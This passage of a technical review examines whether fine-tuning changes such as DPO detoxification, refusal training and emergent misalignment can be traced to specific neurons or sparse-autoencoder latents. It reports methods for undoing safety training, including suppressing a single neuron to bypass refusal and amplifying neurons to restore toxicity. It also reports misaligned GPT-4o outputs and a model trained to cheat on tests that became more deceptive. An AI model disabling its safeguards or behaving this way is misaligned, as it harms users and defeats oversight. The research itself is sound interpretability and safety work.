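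They did this for 15 combinations of five base models and three other programming languages. When the search could keep 12 components, the resulting set beat random sets of the same size in one combination. When it could keep 40, the set beat them in six. With only the 12-component limit, they would have concluded that the preference is almost never localised, as they did in an earlier version of the study.

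The prompts mattered even more. Kumar and colleagues measured how far the models' choice of opening keyword followed the language named in the prompt, on a scale with a maximum of 2. The average was about 1.6 on prompts built to force a choice of language at the next token, but only about 0.01 on ordinary code. In ordinary code, the next token was rarely a keyword that distinguishes languages. No set of components beat the random ones there, because there was so little preference to trace.

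Searches for hallucination neurons have a similar setting, the strength of the L1 penalty, which affects how many neurons are selected. Gao and colleagues found about 35 neurons in Gemma 3 4B. Cavus and colleagues found 9 or 10 in the same model with the same trivia dataset, though the two groups also labelled and scored responses differently. A finding that very few neurons predict a behaviour depends partly on the penalty. Kumar and colleagues recommend reporting results over a range of budgets, which would show whether a conclusion depends on one choice.

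### What a non-unique set can still show

A set of neurons can be a real cause of a behaviour even if another set would have done as well. Chen and colleagues describe the circuits they found as meaningful and causally relevant, but say that none of them is the only mechanism. Méloux and colleagues note that, for some purposes, an explanation only has to predict behaviour or help control it.

Neurons can serve as a monitor even if others correlate closely with them, since it makes little difference which of them the probe reads. The probe must stay accurate on the text where people use it, and the results of Vaddi and Vaddi show that this needs checking for each kind of task. Alternative sets of neurons are a more serious problem for someone trying to remove a behaviour, because suppressing one set may leave another to produce it.

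The best-supported claim about hallucination neurons is that they can be used to detect hallucinations, at least on questions similar to those used in training. The signal also appears to be present before instruction tuning. An effect on over-compliance remains plausible but needs to be compared with the effect of randomly chosen neurons. Effects on factual accuracy are very small or absent. The evidence doesn't support the claim that the signal is located in the particular neurons a probe selects.

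None of these interventions compared a base model with its fine-tuned version. In such a comparison, two sets of neurons may be equally able to produce a behaviour even though fine-tuning changed only one of them. Running both models on the same text would show which set had changed. If both sets had changed, as is likely for closely correlated neurons, a researcher could revert each set separately and then both together. Suppose reverting either set lowers a behaviour's rate from 60% to 55%, but reverting both lowers it to 15%. The two sets would then be largely redundant, and a researcher who tested only one would miss most of their combined effect.

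## Toxicity: how much of the change a few neurons explain

The best-documented attempt to trace a fine-tuning change to specific neurons concerns toxic language, such as insults, slurs and swearing. An early study argued that DPO makes a model less toxic by lowering the activation of a small number of neurons that promote toxic words. A later study, co-written by the first study's lead author, found that those neurons account for about 2% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity, depending on the model.

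### The original account

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, worked mainly with GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons. They trained a probe to tell toxic comments from harmless ones, using the final layer's residual stream averaged over each comment's tokens. It classified 94% of unseen comments correctly. The probe's weights define a toxic direction, and they then looked for value vectors that point the same way. One of the closest belongs to neuron 770 in layer 19, which promotes swear words along with "garbage" and "trash". Another belongs to neuron 771 in layer 12, which promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

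To test whether these vectors affect toxicity, they gave the model 1,199 prompts known to elicit extremely toxic text and subtracted a multiple of one vector from the final residual stream as it generated each token. An automatic classifier scored the toxicity of the output from 0 to 1. Subtracting neuron 770's value vector lowered the average score from 0.453 to 0.305. This is evidence about the direction more than about the neuron, because the subtraction is the same at every token, whether or not neuron 770 fired, and it also removes what other neurons added along that direction.

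They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 generated the preferred continuation without steering and the rejected one while the probe steered it towards toxic text. Because the probe shaped the training data, its direction may look more important than it would with human-written examples. Training cut the toxicity score to 0.208.

Fine-tuning hardly changed the weights. Every parameter matrix had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original, and the toxic value vectors were still in place, but the toxic neurons' activations had dropped. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to an offset, a small and consistent shift in the residual stream away from the inputs that activate those neurons.

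The offset seems to come from tiny changes to a great many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of those vectors moved in the direction opposite to the offset. But most of GPT-2's neurons have slightly negative activations, which reverse the sign of the change and push the residual stream in the offset's direction. So even the original account spread the cause over thousands of neurons. It limited only the last step to a few neurons, with the offset lowering toxicity by reducing the activations of a few toxic ones.

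### Bringing the toxicity back

If DPO leaves the toxic neurons intact, it should be possible to switch them on again. Lee and colleagues took the seven neurons whose value vectors were closest to the toxic direction and multiplied their input weights by ten in the DPO-trained model. Toxicity rose from 0.208 to 0.458, just above the base model's 0.453, and perplexity barely changed.

The conference version of the paper added Llama 2 7B, which has gated MLP blocks. Lee and colleagues did not find the pattern of shifted value vectors in that model's earlier layers, but both factors of the toxic neurons' activations had fallen after DPO. Setting the first factor, $\sigma(k_i\cdot x)$, to 1 in as few as eight neurons raised toxicity from 0.138 to 0.217, and tripling the second raised it to 0.244. The base model scored 0.359, so these interventions undid 36% and 48% of DPO's reduction in toxicity.

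The reversal is good evidence that the capacity for toxic text survives DPO, which matters to anyone worried about how easily safety training can be undone. It is much weaker evidence about how DPO lowered toxicity. Suppose DPO had reduced a neuron's activation from 0.10 to 0.05. Undoing that change would return it to 0.10, but multiplying the neuron's input weights by ten would raise it to roughly 0.5. At five times its original activation, the neuron may well produce toxic text even if the drop to 0.05 had made little difference to toxicity.

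### Measuring the toxic neurons' share

Yang and colleagues put the question more directly: if only the toxic neurons changed as they do under DPO, how much less toxic would the base model become? They trained GPT-2 Medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B on the same kind of toxicity pairs and fitted a new probe to each model, all of which were at least 91% accurate. For each neuron, they computed the change in its projection onto the probe's direction $W$:

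$$\Delta_i=\big(m_i^{\mathrm{pre}}v_i^{\mathrm{pre}}-m_i^{\mathrm{dpo}}v_i^{\mathrm{dpo}}\big)\cdot\frac{W}{\lVert W\rVert}$$

A positive $\Delta_i$ means that the neuron contributes less along the toxic direction after DPO. $\Delta_i$ is the same projected contribution used to rank candidate neurons, but with the sign reversed and the value vector allowed to change. The activations are averaged over 20 generated tokens for each of the 1,199 prompts. If each model's activations were measured on its own continuations, as the description implies, part of the difference between the models comes from differences in the text they generated.

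For the causal test, Yang and colleagues chose the 256 neurons whose value vectors were most closely aligned with the probe. They ran the base model with those neurons set to their average post-DPO activations and scored the output with Detoxify. This test measures sufficiency, in the terms used for cross-model patching. The earlier study used a different classifier, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

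| Model | Base model's toxicity | After patching 256 neurons | After DPO | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 | 16.5% |

For GPT-2, patching lowered toxicity by $0.545-0.465=0.080$ and DPO lowered it by $0.545-0.210=0.335$. The share is $0.080/0.335$, or 23.9%.

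The smallest shares are too uncertain to compare with one another. Llama's 3.1% comes from a drop of 0.008 in average toxicity over 1,199 prompts, and the scores have no error bars. Mistral's share is large enough to take seriously, but its exact value is uncertain because an appendix gives the model's post-DPO toxicity as 0.221 instead of 0.191, which would make the share 18.2%.

Yang and colleagues also tried a stricter definition, keeping only neurons whose value vectors had at least one toxic word among the ten they promoted most. In GPT-2 this left 59 neurons, which still accounted for 19.7% of the effect. The other models had 3 to 14 such neurons, and patching them accounted for 2% or less. The early claim was therefore closest to the truth in GPT-2, the model Lee and colleagues first made it about.

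A minor share of the effect can still be large for so few neurons. In GPT-2 Medium, the 256 neurons are about 0.26% of the network's 98,304, but their share of the effect is some 90 times that. Even in Llama the ratio is about 56, if the small measured effect is real.

### How small opposing shifts add up

Most of the remaining change consists of small shifts in opposite directions. The average shift in activation ranged from 0.66% in Llama to 16.71% in Mistral, though a minority of neurons shifted much more. After DPO, 58% of GPT-2's neurons wrote less along the toxic direction and 42% wrote more. In the other models, 52% or 53% wrote less.

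With hundreds of thousands of neurons, an almost even split between increases and reductions can still leave a large net change. Yang and colleagues found that 53.01% of Llama's 458,752 neurons reduced their projection. If every neuron's projection changed by exactly 0.001, the reductions would total about 243 and the increases about 216, leaving a net reduction of 27.6. A single toxic neuron with 500 times the usual effect would contribute 0.5, less than 2% of the net change. Real shifts vary greatly in size, but they add up in the same way.

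The example also suggests why estimates based on projections can be unstable. A set of neurons that lowers the projection by 2.8 accounts for 10% of the net reduction, but only about 1% of the total reduction before increases cancel most of it. Two earlier versions of the analysis estimated the toxic neurons' share by projection. *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* put it at 31.8%, and *Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO* put it at 4.9%. Different denominators could explain the gap, but so could a difference in how many neurons were counted as toxic.

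Both groups suspect that DPO spreads its changes so thinly because training penalises differences from the original model. That is plausible, but neither group varied the penalty to see whether the changes became more concentrated.

### Four groups of neurons

Yang and colleagues propose an alternative to the account they criticise. They sort all neurons with a positive $\Delta_i$, about half of the total, into four groups by whether the value vector points towards or away from the toxic direction and whether the neuron's average activation before DPO was positive or negative.

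| Group | Value vector points | Activation before DPO | Change under DPO | Share of the four groups in GPT-2 | Share in Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP | Towards toxicity | Positive | Falls | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| TN | Towards toxicity | Negative | Falls | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| AP | Away from toxicity | Positive | Rises | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| AN | Away from toxicity | Negative | Rises | 50.9% | 25.5% |

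TP neurons, the kind Lee and colleagues considered, add toxicity to the stream, and DPO makes them add less. AN neurons also add toxicity, because their negative activations multiply vectors that point away from it. DPO raises these activations towards zero, which removes some of the toxicity. Some of these vectors, when reversed, promote swear words as clearly as neuron 770 does. The earlier method misses AN neurons because it searches for value vectors that point towards the toxic direction.

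Neurons in the other two groups already pushed the model away from toxic output, and DPO strengthens that push. For example, an AP neuron whose activation rises from 1.0 to 1.1 adds 10% more of a vector that points away from toxic words.

The groups are useful for sorting the neurons, but their existence is not a finding about DPO. Because the value vectors barely change, a neuron can write less along the toxic direction only if its activation falls when its value vector points towards toxicity, or rises when the vector points away. The column of changes in the table therefore follows from how Yang and colleagues selected the neurons. Every neuron with a positive $\Delta_i$ must also fall into one of the groups, and the same would be true for any other direction in the residual stream.

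The group sizes are also unsurprising. If two independent coin flips assigned each neuron to a group, each group would hold a quarter of the neurons, and Llama's groups are almost exactly that size. GPT-2's groups are uneven mostly because a large majority of its neurons have negative average activations.

Across all neurons, Yang and colleagues found almost no correlation between how far a neuron's activation moved and how closely its value vector matched the probe (0.004 or less in every model). They describe the shifts as largely random. A tilt of 53 to 47 is slight, and a correlation dominated by a few very large shifts could miss it. Still, the near-zero correlation fits poorly with the idea that DPO carefully adjusts each neuron according to its orientation.

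### Testing the positive account

Yang and colleagues tested the groups by patching them into the base model one after another, so each row below includes the neurons in the row above. The percentages are shares of DPO's effect, calculated as before from the team's toxicity scores.

| Groups patched | GPT-2 | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP | 41% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| TP and AN | 98% | 12% | 62% | 63% |
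| TP, AN and TN | 105% | 41% | 74% | 85% |
| All four | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

Patching all four groups made GPT-2 and Mistral less toxic than DPO did (0.139 against 0.210, and 0.138 against 0.191), but left Llama and Gemma more toxic than DPO did (0.278 against 0.241, and 0.260 against 0.245). Yang and colleagues suggest that patching can reduce toxicity more than DPO because it leaves out the neurons that DPO shifted in the wrong direction. When they patched only those neurons, toxicity rose in all four models, from 0.545 to 0.853 in GPT-2, though this also damaged GPT-2's ability to predict text.

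These results support the probe, because when neurons write less along its direction, their combined effect is to make the output less toxic. But the results are weak evidence that the change is located in the four groups. Yang and colleagues chose neurons that had moved in the helpful direction, and the selection covers about half the network. Patching all the helpful changes and none of the unhelpful ones should work well almost regardless of how DPO had distributed them. Yang and colleagues also do not report the result of patching every MLP neuron, which would show how much of DPO's effect passes through the MLP neurons.

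The patching procedure raises another doubt. As described, it gives about half of a model's neurons the same activation on every token, which one would expect to ruin the model's text. Yet Llama's log perplexity stayed at 1.94, and the overlap between its continuations and real Wikipedia text fell only from 0.225 to 0.207. Either these neurons' responses to context matter surprisingly little, or the patching changed their activations less than the description implies.

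The groups also depend on treating toxicity as one direction. In GPT-2, Yang and colleagues tried three directions instead, which roughly matched strong swearing, milder insults and sexual terms. About 75% of value vectors then pointed towards at least one of these and away from another, so most neurons no longer belonged to a single group.

A separate experiment avoids the circular selection because it uses no information from a DPO-trained model. Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of the base model's neurons by 1% each, lowering or raising each neuron's output according to its alignment with the probe. Toxicity fell to 0.203 in GPT-2, 0.241 in Llama, 0.216 in Gemma and 0.125 in Mistral, matching DPO in Llama and beating it in the others, though the match with Wikipedia text became somewhat worse. Small, coordinated shifts can therefore reduce toxicity at least as much as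 DPO does. It is unclear whether DPO works this way, because its own shifts correlate so little with the probe. Changing 50% of the neurons by 5% each worked less well in every model, which is difficult to explain if the shifts simply add up.

### What the dispute settles

The effect of patching a group of neurons evidently depends on what else has changed, as the table of groups shows. In Llama, patching the TP group, about 61,000 neurons, had no more effect than patching the 256 toxic-aligned ones. The AP group is about the same size, but when Yang and colleagues added it last, it supplied another 44% of DPO's effect. In Mistral, patching the 256 neurons had a larger effect than patching about 71,000 TP neurons. The 3.1% share for Llama's toxic neurons is therefore their effect when patched alone, and it might be larger alongside the other changes.

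Neither study reports returning the 256 neurons to their base activations in the DPO-trained model, which would show how much toxicity comes back. Lee and colleagues ran the closest test, but they amplified the neurons far beyond their base activations.

Even with that gap, the claim that DPO works mainly by lowering the activations of a few toxic neurons has not held up. In GPT-2, and probably in Mistral, the named neurons do contribute, but patching them alone accounts for less than half of the reduction in toxicity. In Llama and Gemma, their measured effect is close to zero. Yang and colleagues attribute the reduction to shifts across "a majority of MLP neurons" in the published version of their paper; in an earlier version, they wrote "all". Their evidence fits a widespread change better than a concentrated one, but it does not identify which of those shifts the reduction depends on.

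## Refusal and safety training: from thousands of neurons to one

Safety training also teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and estimates of how many neurons this involves vary widely. One team reproduced most of the effect of safety training by copying about 20,000 neurons, while another claims that a single neuron can control refusal. Both results could be correct, because the teams ran different tests on different models.

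### Reproducing a safety gain with 20,000 neurons

The largest estimate comes from *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, a study that first appeared in 2024 and that its team later revised. They trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on ordinary conversations, then used DPO to make them prefer harmless responses. To find out what DPO had changed, they compared the activations of the supervised and DPO-trained models on the supervised model's own responses to 200 prompts, about 40,000 tokens in all. A neuron's change score is the root mean square of the difference:

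$$s_i=\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[m_i^{\mathrm{dpo}}(t)-m_i^{\mathrm{sft}}(t)\big]^2}$$

Because of the squaring, increases and decreases can't cancel out.

The team then had the less safe models answer harmful prompts while copying in the DPO-trained model's activations, token by token, for the 20,000 neurons with the highest scores. This recovered over 90% of DPO's safety gain, while copying activations for the same number of random neurons from the same layers did not. The 20,000 neurons make up 5.7% of the neurons in Llama 2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. When the team repeated the training with five random seeds, the resulting lists of neurons overlapped by more than 95%.

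This is good evidence of sufficiency, but the random control is less demanding than it looks. Most neurons hardly changed during DPO. In Llama 2, only 876 had a change score above 0.1, and the cut-off for the top 20,000 was about 0.035. Copying a random neuron therefore usually replaces its activation with a nearly identical one, which can't have much effect. The same problem affects another of the team's tests, in which groups of 20,000 neurons had less effect the lower they ranked. A stricter control would use neurons that had changed just as much for some other reason.

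The training method also made a neuron-level result more likely. The team used (IA)³, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns multipliers for activations, and applied it to the second projection of each MLP block, giving one multiplier per neuron. DPO therefore could not change the attention weights, and copying every neuron's scaled activation into the original model would have reproduced the trained model exactly. The team acknowledges that training all the weights might give a different result.

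The 20,000 neurons are a small share of each network, but about 80 times the number of toxic-aligned neurons that researchers patched in the toxicity experiments. Llama 2's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so 20,000 value vectors could together write in any direction. The team also chose the same number for all three models, although the largest has almost twice as many neurons as the smallest. So while 20,000 neurons proved to be enough, the figure does not estimate how many DPO needed.

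The change from safety training looks far more concentrated than the change in the toxicity experiments. Patching about 5% of the neurons recovered 90% of the safety effect, while recovering 85% or more of the toxicity effect took about half of the MLP neurons. Differences in patching probably account for some of the gap. The toxicity experiments gave each neuron a single average activation, while the safety experiments copied its activation on the exact token being processed. That activation depends on everything the DPO-trained model computed in earlier layers, including the output of neurons that were not patched.

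### Safety neurons and helpfulness neurons

The same team applied its method to models trained on other preferences and found that safety training and helpfulness training often changed the same neurons most. The two sets of most-changed neurons had about 15,000 in common, compared with about 1,100 expected by chance for Llama 2. Rankings from training on reasoning or information extraction were much less similar to the safety ranking.

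Part of this overlap may come from the change score itself, because neurons with large activations tend to rank highly whatever the model is learning. But this can't explain all of the overlap, since it should have made the reasoning rankings similar too.

The team also tested the shared neurons causally. Copying their activations from the helpfulness-trained model into the safety-trained one made responses more helpful and less safe in all three models. Copying in the other direction did the reverse. In Llama 2, the first swap raised the harmfulness score by 9.7 and the helpfulness score by 9.3, while the second lowered them by 12.9 and 3.5. (The two scores come from different models and don't share a scale.)

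The team sees this as an explanation of the "alignment tax", the loss of helpfulness that can come with safety training, because the two goals require different activations from the same neurons. The overlap also makes "safety neuron" a misleading name for most of the list, since these neurons affect the model's responses more generally and safety training is just one way to adjust them. Their value vectors also give little sign of a special role in safety. Some of the highest-ranked neurons promote words for food, conjunctions or closing brackets.

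### Refusal in base and instruct models

*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (May 2026) compared eight Llama and Qwen models, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, with their instruction-tuned versions. In each model, the team at Nous Research, an AI company, suppressed the 0.1% of neurons whose activations differed most between harmful and benign prompts. The table shows the share of 100 harmful prompts that each model refused before and after the neurons were suppressed.

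| Model | Base version | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2% → 0% | 43% → 20% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4% → 8% | 58% → 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% → 2% | 89% → 5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12% → 3% | 73% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5% → 3% | 97% → 26% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 14% → 11% | 93% → 34% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20% → 16% | 83% → 13% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 35% → 21% | 66% → 5% |

Refusals fell by more than half in every instruct model. Average accuracy on MMLU stayed within a point of its original value, so the models had not simply broken down. In the base models, changing the selected neurons' activations altered the topic or wording of the text but did not make the models refuse. The team concludes that fine-tuning turns an existing ability to distinguish harmful prompts into a mechanism that controls refusal.

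The team reports no comparison with random neurons. Suppressing random neurons would probably have had much less effect, since the effects are large and general knowledge survived, but a control would show how much of the drop is specific to the selected ones. Most of the base models also refused too rarely for suppression to reduce refusal much. Qwen2.5 72B refused more often, and suppression cut its refusal rate from 35% to 21%, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the base neurons have no effect on refusal.

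The study's measurements are inconsistent. Before any intervention, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct has a refusal rate of 43% in the table but 90% in a second set of results. The team attributes the difference to having used fewer prompts to select the neurons, but the choice of neurons can't affect the refusal rate before the intervention. In the second set, refusals fell by less than half in two of the eight instruct models.

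The team counted refusals by searching for keywords, which can miss what a response does. Keyword refusals fell by an average of 54 percentage points for Llama and 67 for Qwen, but when another language model graded the responses for harmful content, scores rose by an average of only 6% for Llama and 31% for Qwen. Many responses without refusal keywords evidently contained little harmful help. Li and colleagues found a similar gap between keyword counts and harmfulness scores in some vision-language models.

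### Does fine-tuning replace the neurons?

The Nous Research team also compared the neurons in two of the model pairs and concluded that fine-tuning "largely replaces individual neurons". Of the 200 neurons that best separated harmful from benign prompts in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, only 17 were also in the base model's top 200. For Qwen2.5 3B, the overlap was 28.

These overlaps are small, but far larger than chance. Llama 3.2 1B has about 131,000 neurons, so two random lists of 200 would share

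$$\frac{200\times200}{131{,}072}\approx0.3$$

neurons. A fairer baseline takes into account that both lists draw heavily on the last three layers, which hold 82% of the neurons on the base list and 87% of those on the instruct list. Random lists with those proportions would share about 1.2 neurons. The actual overlap is still some 14 times as large, so the base model's neurons carry over to a considerable extent.

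It is also unclear how much of the turnover comes from fine-tuning. The team appears to have used only eight harmful and eight benign prompts to make these lists, and did not report how much a list changes when the same model is given different prompts. Zhou and colleagues found that lists of top neurons vary between sets of documents even in an unchanged model, and lists based on so few prompts could easily vary more.

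For two tasks that base models can already do, the team also found little overlap between the neurons identified before and after fine-tuning: 15% to 29% for naming capitals and 12% to 20% for subject–verb agreement. In Qwen, the list of neurons for agreement changed more than the list for refusal. Low overlap is therefore not specific to refusal, and it is weak evidence that fine-tuning built a new refusal mechanism.

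Researchers disagree about whether any search for safety neurons gives a stable answer. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported that these neurons make up less than 1% of the total. Its method counts rows and columns of both attention and MLP matrices as neurons. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) re-tested the method with ten sets of harmful prompts, producing one list of neurons per set. In four models, 48% to 62% of the neurons that appeared on any list appeared on all ten. After removing neurons that the method also selected for harmless requests, this share was only 14% to 19%.

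They conclude that current techniques fail to find a stable region responsible for safety. For the full lists, this seems too pessimistic. A ten-way overlap counts a neuron as shared only if it is on every list, while every stray neuron on a single list adds to the total. If all ten lists were the same length and 94% of each belonged to a common core, with the rest unique to that list, the overlap would be

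$$\frac{0.94}{0.94+10\times0.06}\approx0.61$$

which is close to the highest figure they found. The result for neurons specific to safety is harder to explain away. With an overlap of 16%, no more than about two-thirds of such a list could be common to all ten, and the true share could be much lower.

*NeST* (2026) reports more favourable figures for a method based on probes. Its lists of neurons overlapped by more than 90% across different sets of harmful prompts in most models, probably partly because the harmless prompts stayed the same. Refitting the probe with another random seed gave an average Jaccard similarity of 77%. Together, the studies suggest that searches can repeatedly find many of the same neurons, but that a good number of those neurons are also involved in processing ordinary requests.

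### When training on mathematics weakens safety

Safety can also decline when a model learns something unrelated. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight open models on mathematics problems with worked solutions. After training on GSM8K, a set of word problems, the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful response rose by an average of 5 percentage points. The share hardly changed when the training data kept the problems but asked the models only to copy information from them, so exposure to mathematical text was not enough to cause the rise.

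Yan and colleagues then looked for neurons associated with refusal by comparing harmful requests with reworded versions that the models were more certain to refuse. They disabled the safety-critical neurons they found and, as a control, the same number of randomly chosen ones.

| Average change | Safety-critical neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of harmful responses | +13.3% | −2.2% |
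| Accuracy on mathematics | −18.2% | −7.3% |

The selected neurons matter for safety, because disabling them made the models more harmful and disabling random ones did not. But disabling them also damaged performance in mathematics about two and a half times as much as disabling random neurons did. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that safety and reasoning depend on some of the same neurons, so training a model on one can weaken the other. Alternatively, the selected neurons may just be more active than the random ones, in which case disabling them would disrupt almost any task. Comparing them with random neurons of similar activation size would help distinguish these explanations.

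To test the idea of competition, they measured how much activations shrank on harmful requests after fine-tuning, $\delta^-_{\mathrm{safe}}$, and how much they grew on mathematics problems, $\delta^+_{\mathrm{math}}$. They combined the two as a harmonic mean:

$$\mathrm{RAS}=\frac{2\,\delta^-_{\mathrm{safe}}\,\delta^+_{\mathrm{math}}}{\delta^-_{\mathrm{safe}}+\delta^+_{\mathrm{math}}}$$

This reciprocal activation shift is large only when both changes are large. The score is zero if one change is 0.4 and the other is zero, but 0.2 if both are 0.2. Across eight training checkpoints of Qwen3-4B, the score had a correlation of 0.89 with the rise in harmful responses. The correlation averaged 0.65 across four models, compared with 0.06 when Yan and colleagues computed the score from random neurons.

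The evidence for competition is suggestive at best. Growth on mathematics alone correlated with harmful responses at 0.54 on average, so adding the safety term improved the prediction only modestly. Any measure that rises steadily during training will also correlate with harmful responses if those rise too. The results also varied by model: in OLMo2-1B, random neurons did almost as well as the safety-critical ones (0.68 against 0.71), and in Phi3.5-Mini the score's correlation was only 0.30.

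### How one neuron and 20,000 can both be right

Kazemi, Chegini and Safi claim in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* that suppressing any one of several neurons is enough to stop refusal in seven models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

This result and the earlier ones concern different changes. In *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, the 20,000 neurons reproduced the gain from DPO on harmlessness data, and DPO started from a supervised model that already refused some harmful requests. The studies that suppress neurons in finished instruct models remove everything those neurons contribute, not just what one stage of training added.

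The tests also differ in whether they remove a behaviour or install it, and removal can take far fewer neurons. In a hypothetical model that refuses whenever an internal score exceeds 1.0, safety training raises the score for some harmful request from 0 to 1.1. One neuron supplies 0.12 of this increase, and 20,000 others together supply the remaining 0.98. Suppressing the one neuron lowers the score to 0.98, and the model stops refusing. Giving the base model that neuron's new activation raises its score only to 0.12, which is too low for a refusal. To make the base model refuse, a researcher would have to copy the activations of enough neurons to supply more than 90% of the 1.1 increase.

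In this example, the one neuron has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0, but it accounts for only 11% of what training added. It would no longer determine the outcome for a more blatant request with a score of 1.5, because the other neurons would keep the total well above the threshold. Kazemi and colleagues report an effect across many kinds of harmful request, which suggests that their neuron has a larger role than this one and may be a gate through which much of the signal passes.

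Even a true gate would be only part of what safety training teaches, because the model must also recognise harmful requests and write something suitable in place of the answer. Blocking the gate would stop refusals but leave both of these abilities intact. The experiment with 20,000 neurons measured the harmfulness of whole responses, so it had to transfer enough of the trained behaviour to change them from beginning to end.

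## Emergent misalignment: a broad change traced to features and attention heads

Researchers studying toxicity or refusal usually train a model on data that target the behaviour they measure, but in emergent misalignment the measured behaviour does not appear in the training data. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

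Fine-tuning on bad advice has the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, then asked it for ten quick ways to make money. Its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found them in 20% of samples on eight selected questions but in only 6% on a set of 48, as Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*.

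Emergent misalignment is a hard test for localisation. A neuron that fires more on insecure code may not influence answers about money or politics, so researchers can't look for the cause on the training topic alone. Training on bad legal or medical advice produces the same broad behaviour, so a unit that explains it in one model should explain it in the others. Small effects are hard to measure because misaligned answers are usually a minority and another language model has to identify them. As with refusal, an intervention can also seem to work just by making the answers incoherent.

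### The toxic persona latent

To search for the cause, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at a middle layer of the pre-trained model underlying GPT-4o. The autoencoder has 2.1 million latents, 64 of which are active on any one token. They then applied it, unchanged, to the chat model before and after fine-tuning on bad data.

The researchers first ranked the latents using nine fine-tuned models, one trained on insecure code and the others on obviously wrong advice in eight fields. They measured how much each latent's average activation rose on 44 prompts chosen to elicit misalignment, then averaged the increase over the nine models. Each latent's number is its place in this ranking.

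The 1,000 latents that had risen most went on to a causal test. Wang and colleagues steered the original chat model by adding a multiple of each latent's direction $d_k$ to the residual stream $h$ at every token:

$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha d_k$$

The researchers first used the same steering strength for every latent, 0.4 times the typical size of the layer's activations. For each of the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment, they then tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and kept the highest at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. This left ten latents. Subtracting these latents' directions from the fine-tuned models' activations made the models less misaligned.

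The strongest of the ten was latent #10, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" latent. In ordinary text, it responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. In chats, it responds to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), especially those that tell the model to play a character without rules. Its peak activation distinguished these persona prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with 0.93. Many of the other nine latents respond to sarcasm or satire.

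Among the models examined, the increase in latent #10 perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This result is weaker than it sounds because the latent was chosen partly for how much it rose in several of those same models. The experiments with mixed data are more informative. The latent's activation rose substantially when only 5% of the training data were bad, although the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared only when bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code. The latent also rose in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests, which scored 0% for misalignment but had become more deceptive. An increase in the latent may therefore give early warning of problems, but it doesn't by itself mean that a model will give misaligned answers.

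Steering shows that the direction can produce and suppress misalignment, but not how much of the change from fine-tuning it accounts for. Wang and colleagues set the steering strength to get the largest effect without too much incoherence, not to match the effect of fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues' test for toxicity had the same limitation. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the same research as Wang and colleagues' paper, calls this kind of steering a "blunt instrument" and reports that subtracting the direction almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice.

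A further experiment suggests why training raises latent #10. Steering the original model towards the toxic persona lowered its loss on every dataset of wrong advice and raised it on almost every dataset of correct advice. Gradient descent could therefore make the wrong advice more probable by strengthening the persona, even though the persona also affects answers on other subjects.

### What the autoencoder could not find

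Latent #10 is a direction in the residual stream, not a neuron. Fine-tuning could raise its activation through large changes in a few neurons or tiny shifts in many, as seems to happen when DPO reduces toxicity. The result therefore narrows down what changed in the representation but doesn't identify which neurons changed it.

The autoencoder's directions were also fixed before the fine-tuning, so the ranking can't show that fine-tuning only strengthened existing features. If fine-tuning had created a new direction midway between two existing ones, both old latents would probably have become more active, and a researcher would have reported two existing features growing stronger. A new direction could also have ended up in the reconstruction error, where nobody would have seen it. The steering experiment is better evidence that the capacity was already there, because the original GPT-4o gave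 misaligned answers when Wang and colleagues added the direction. They suggest that longer fine-tuning might require other tools, such as crosscoders.

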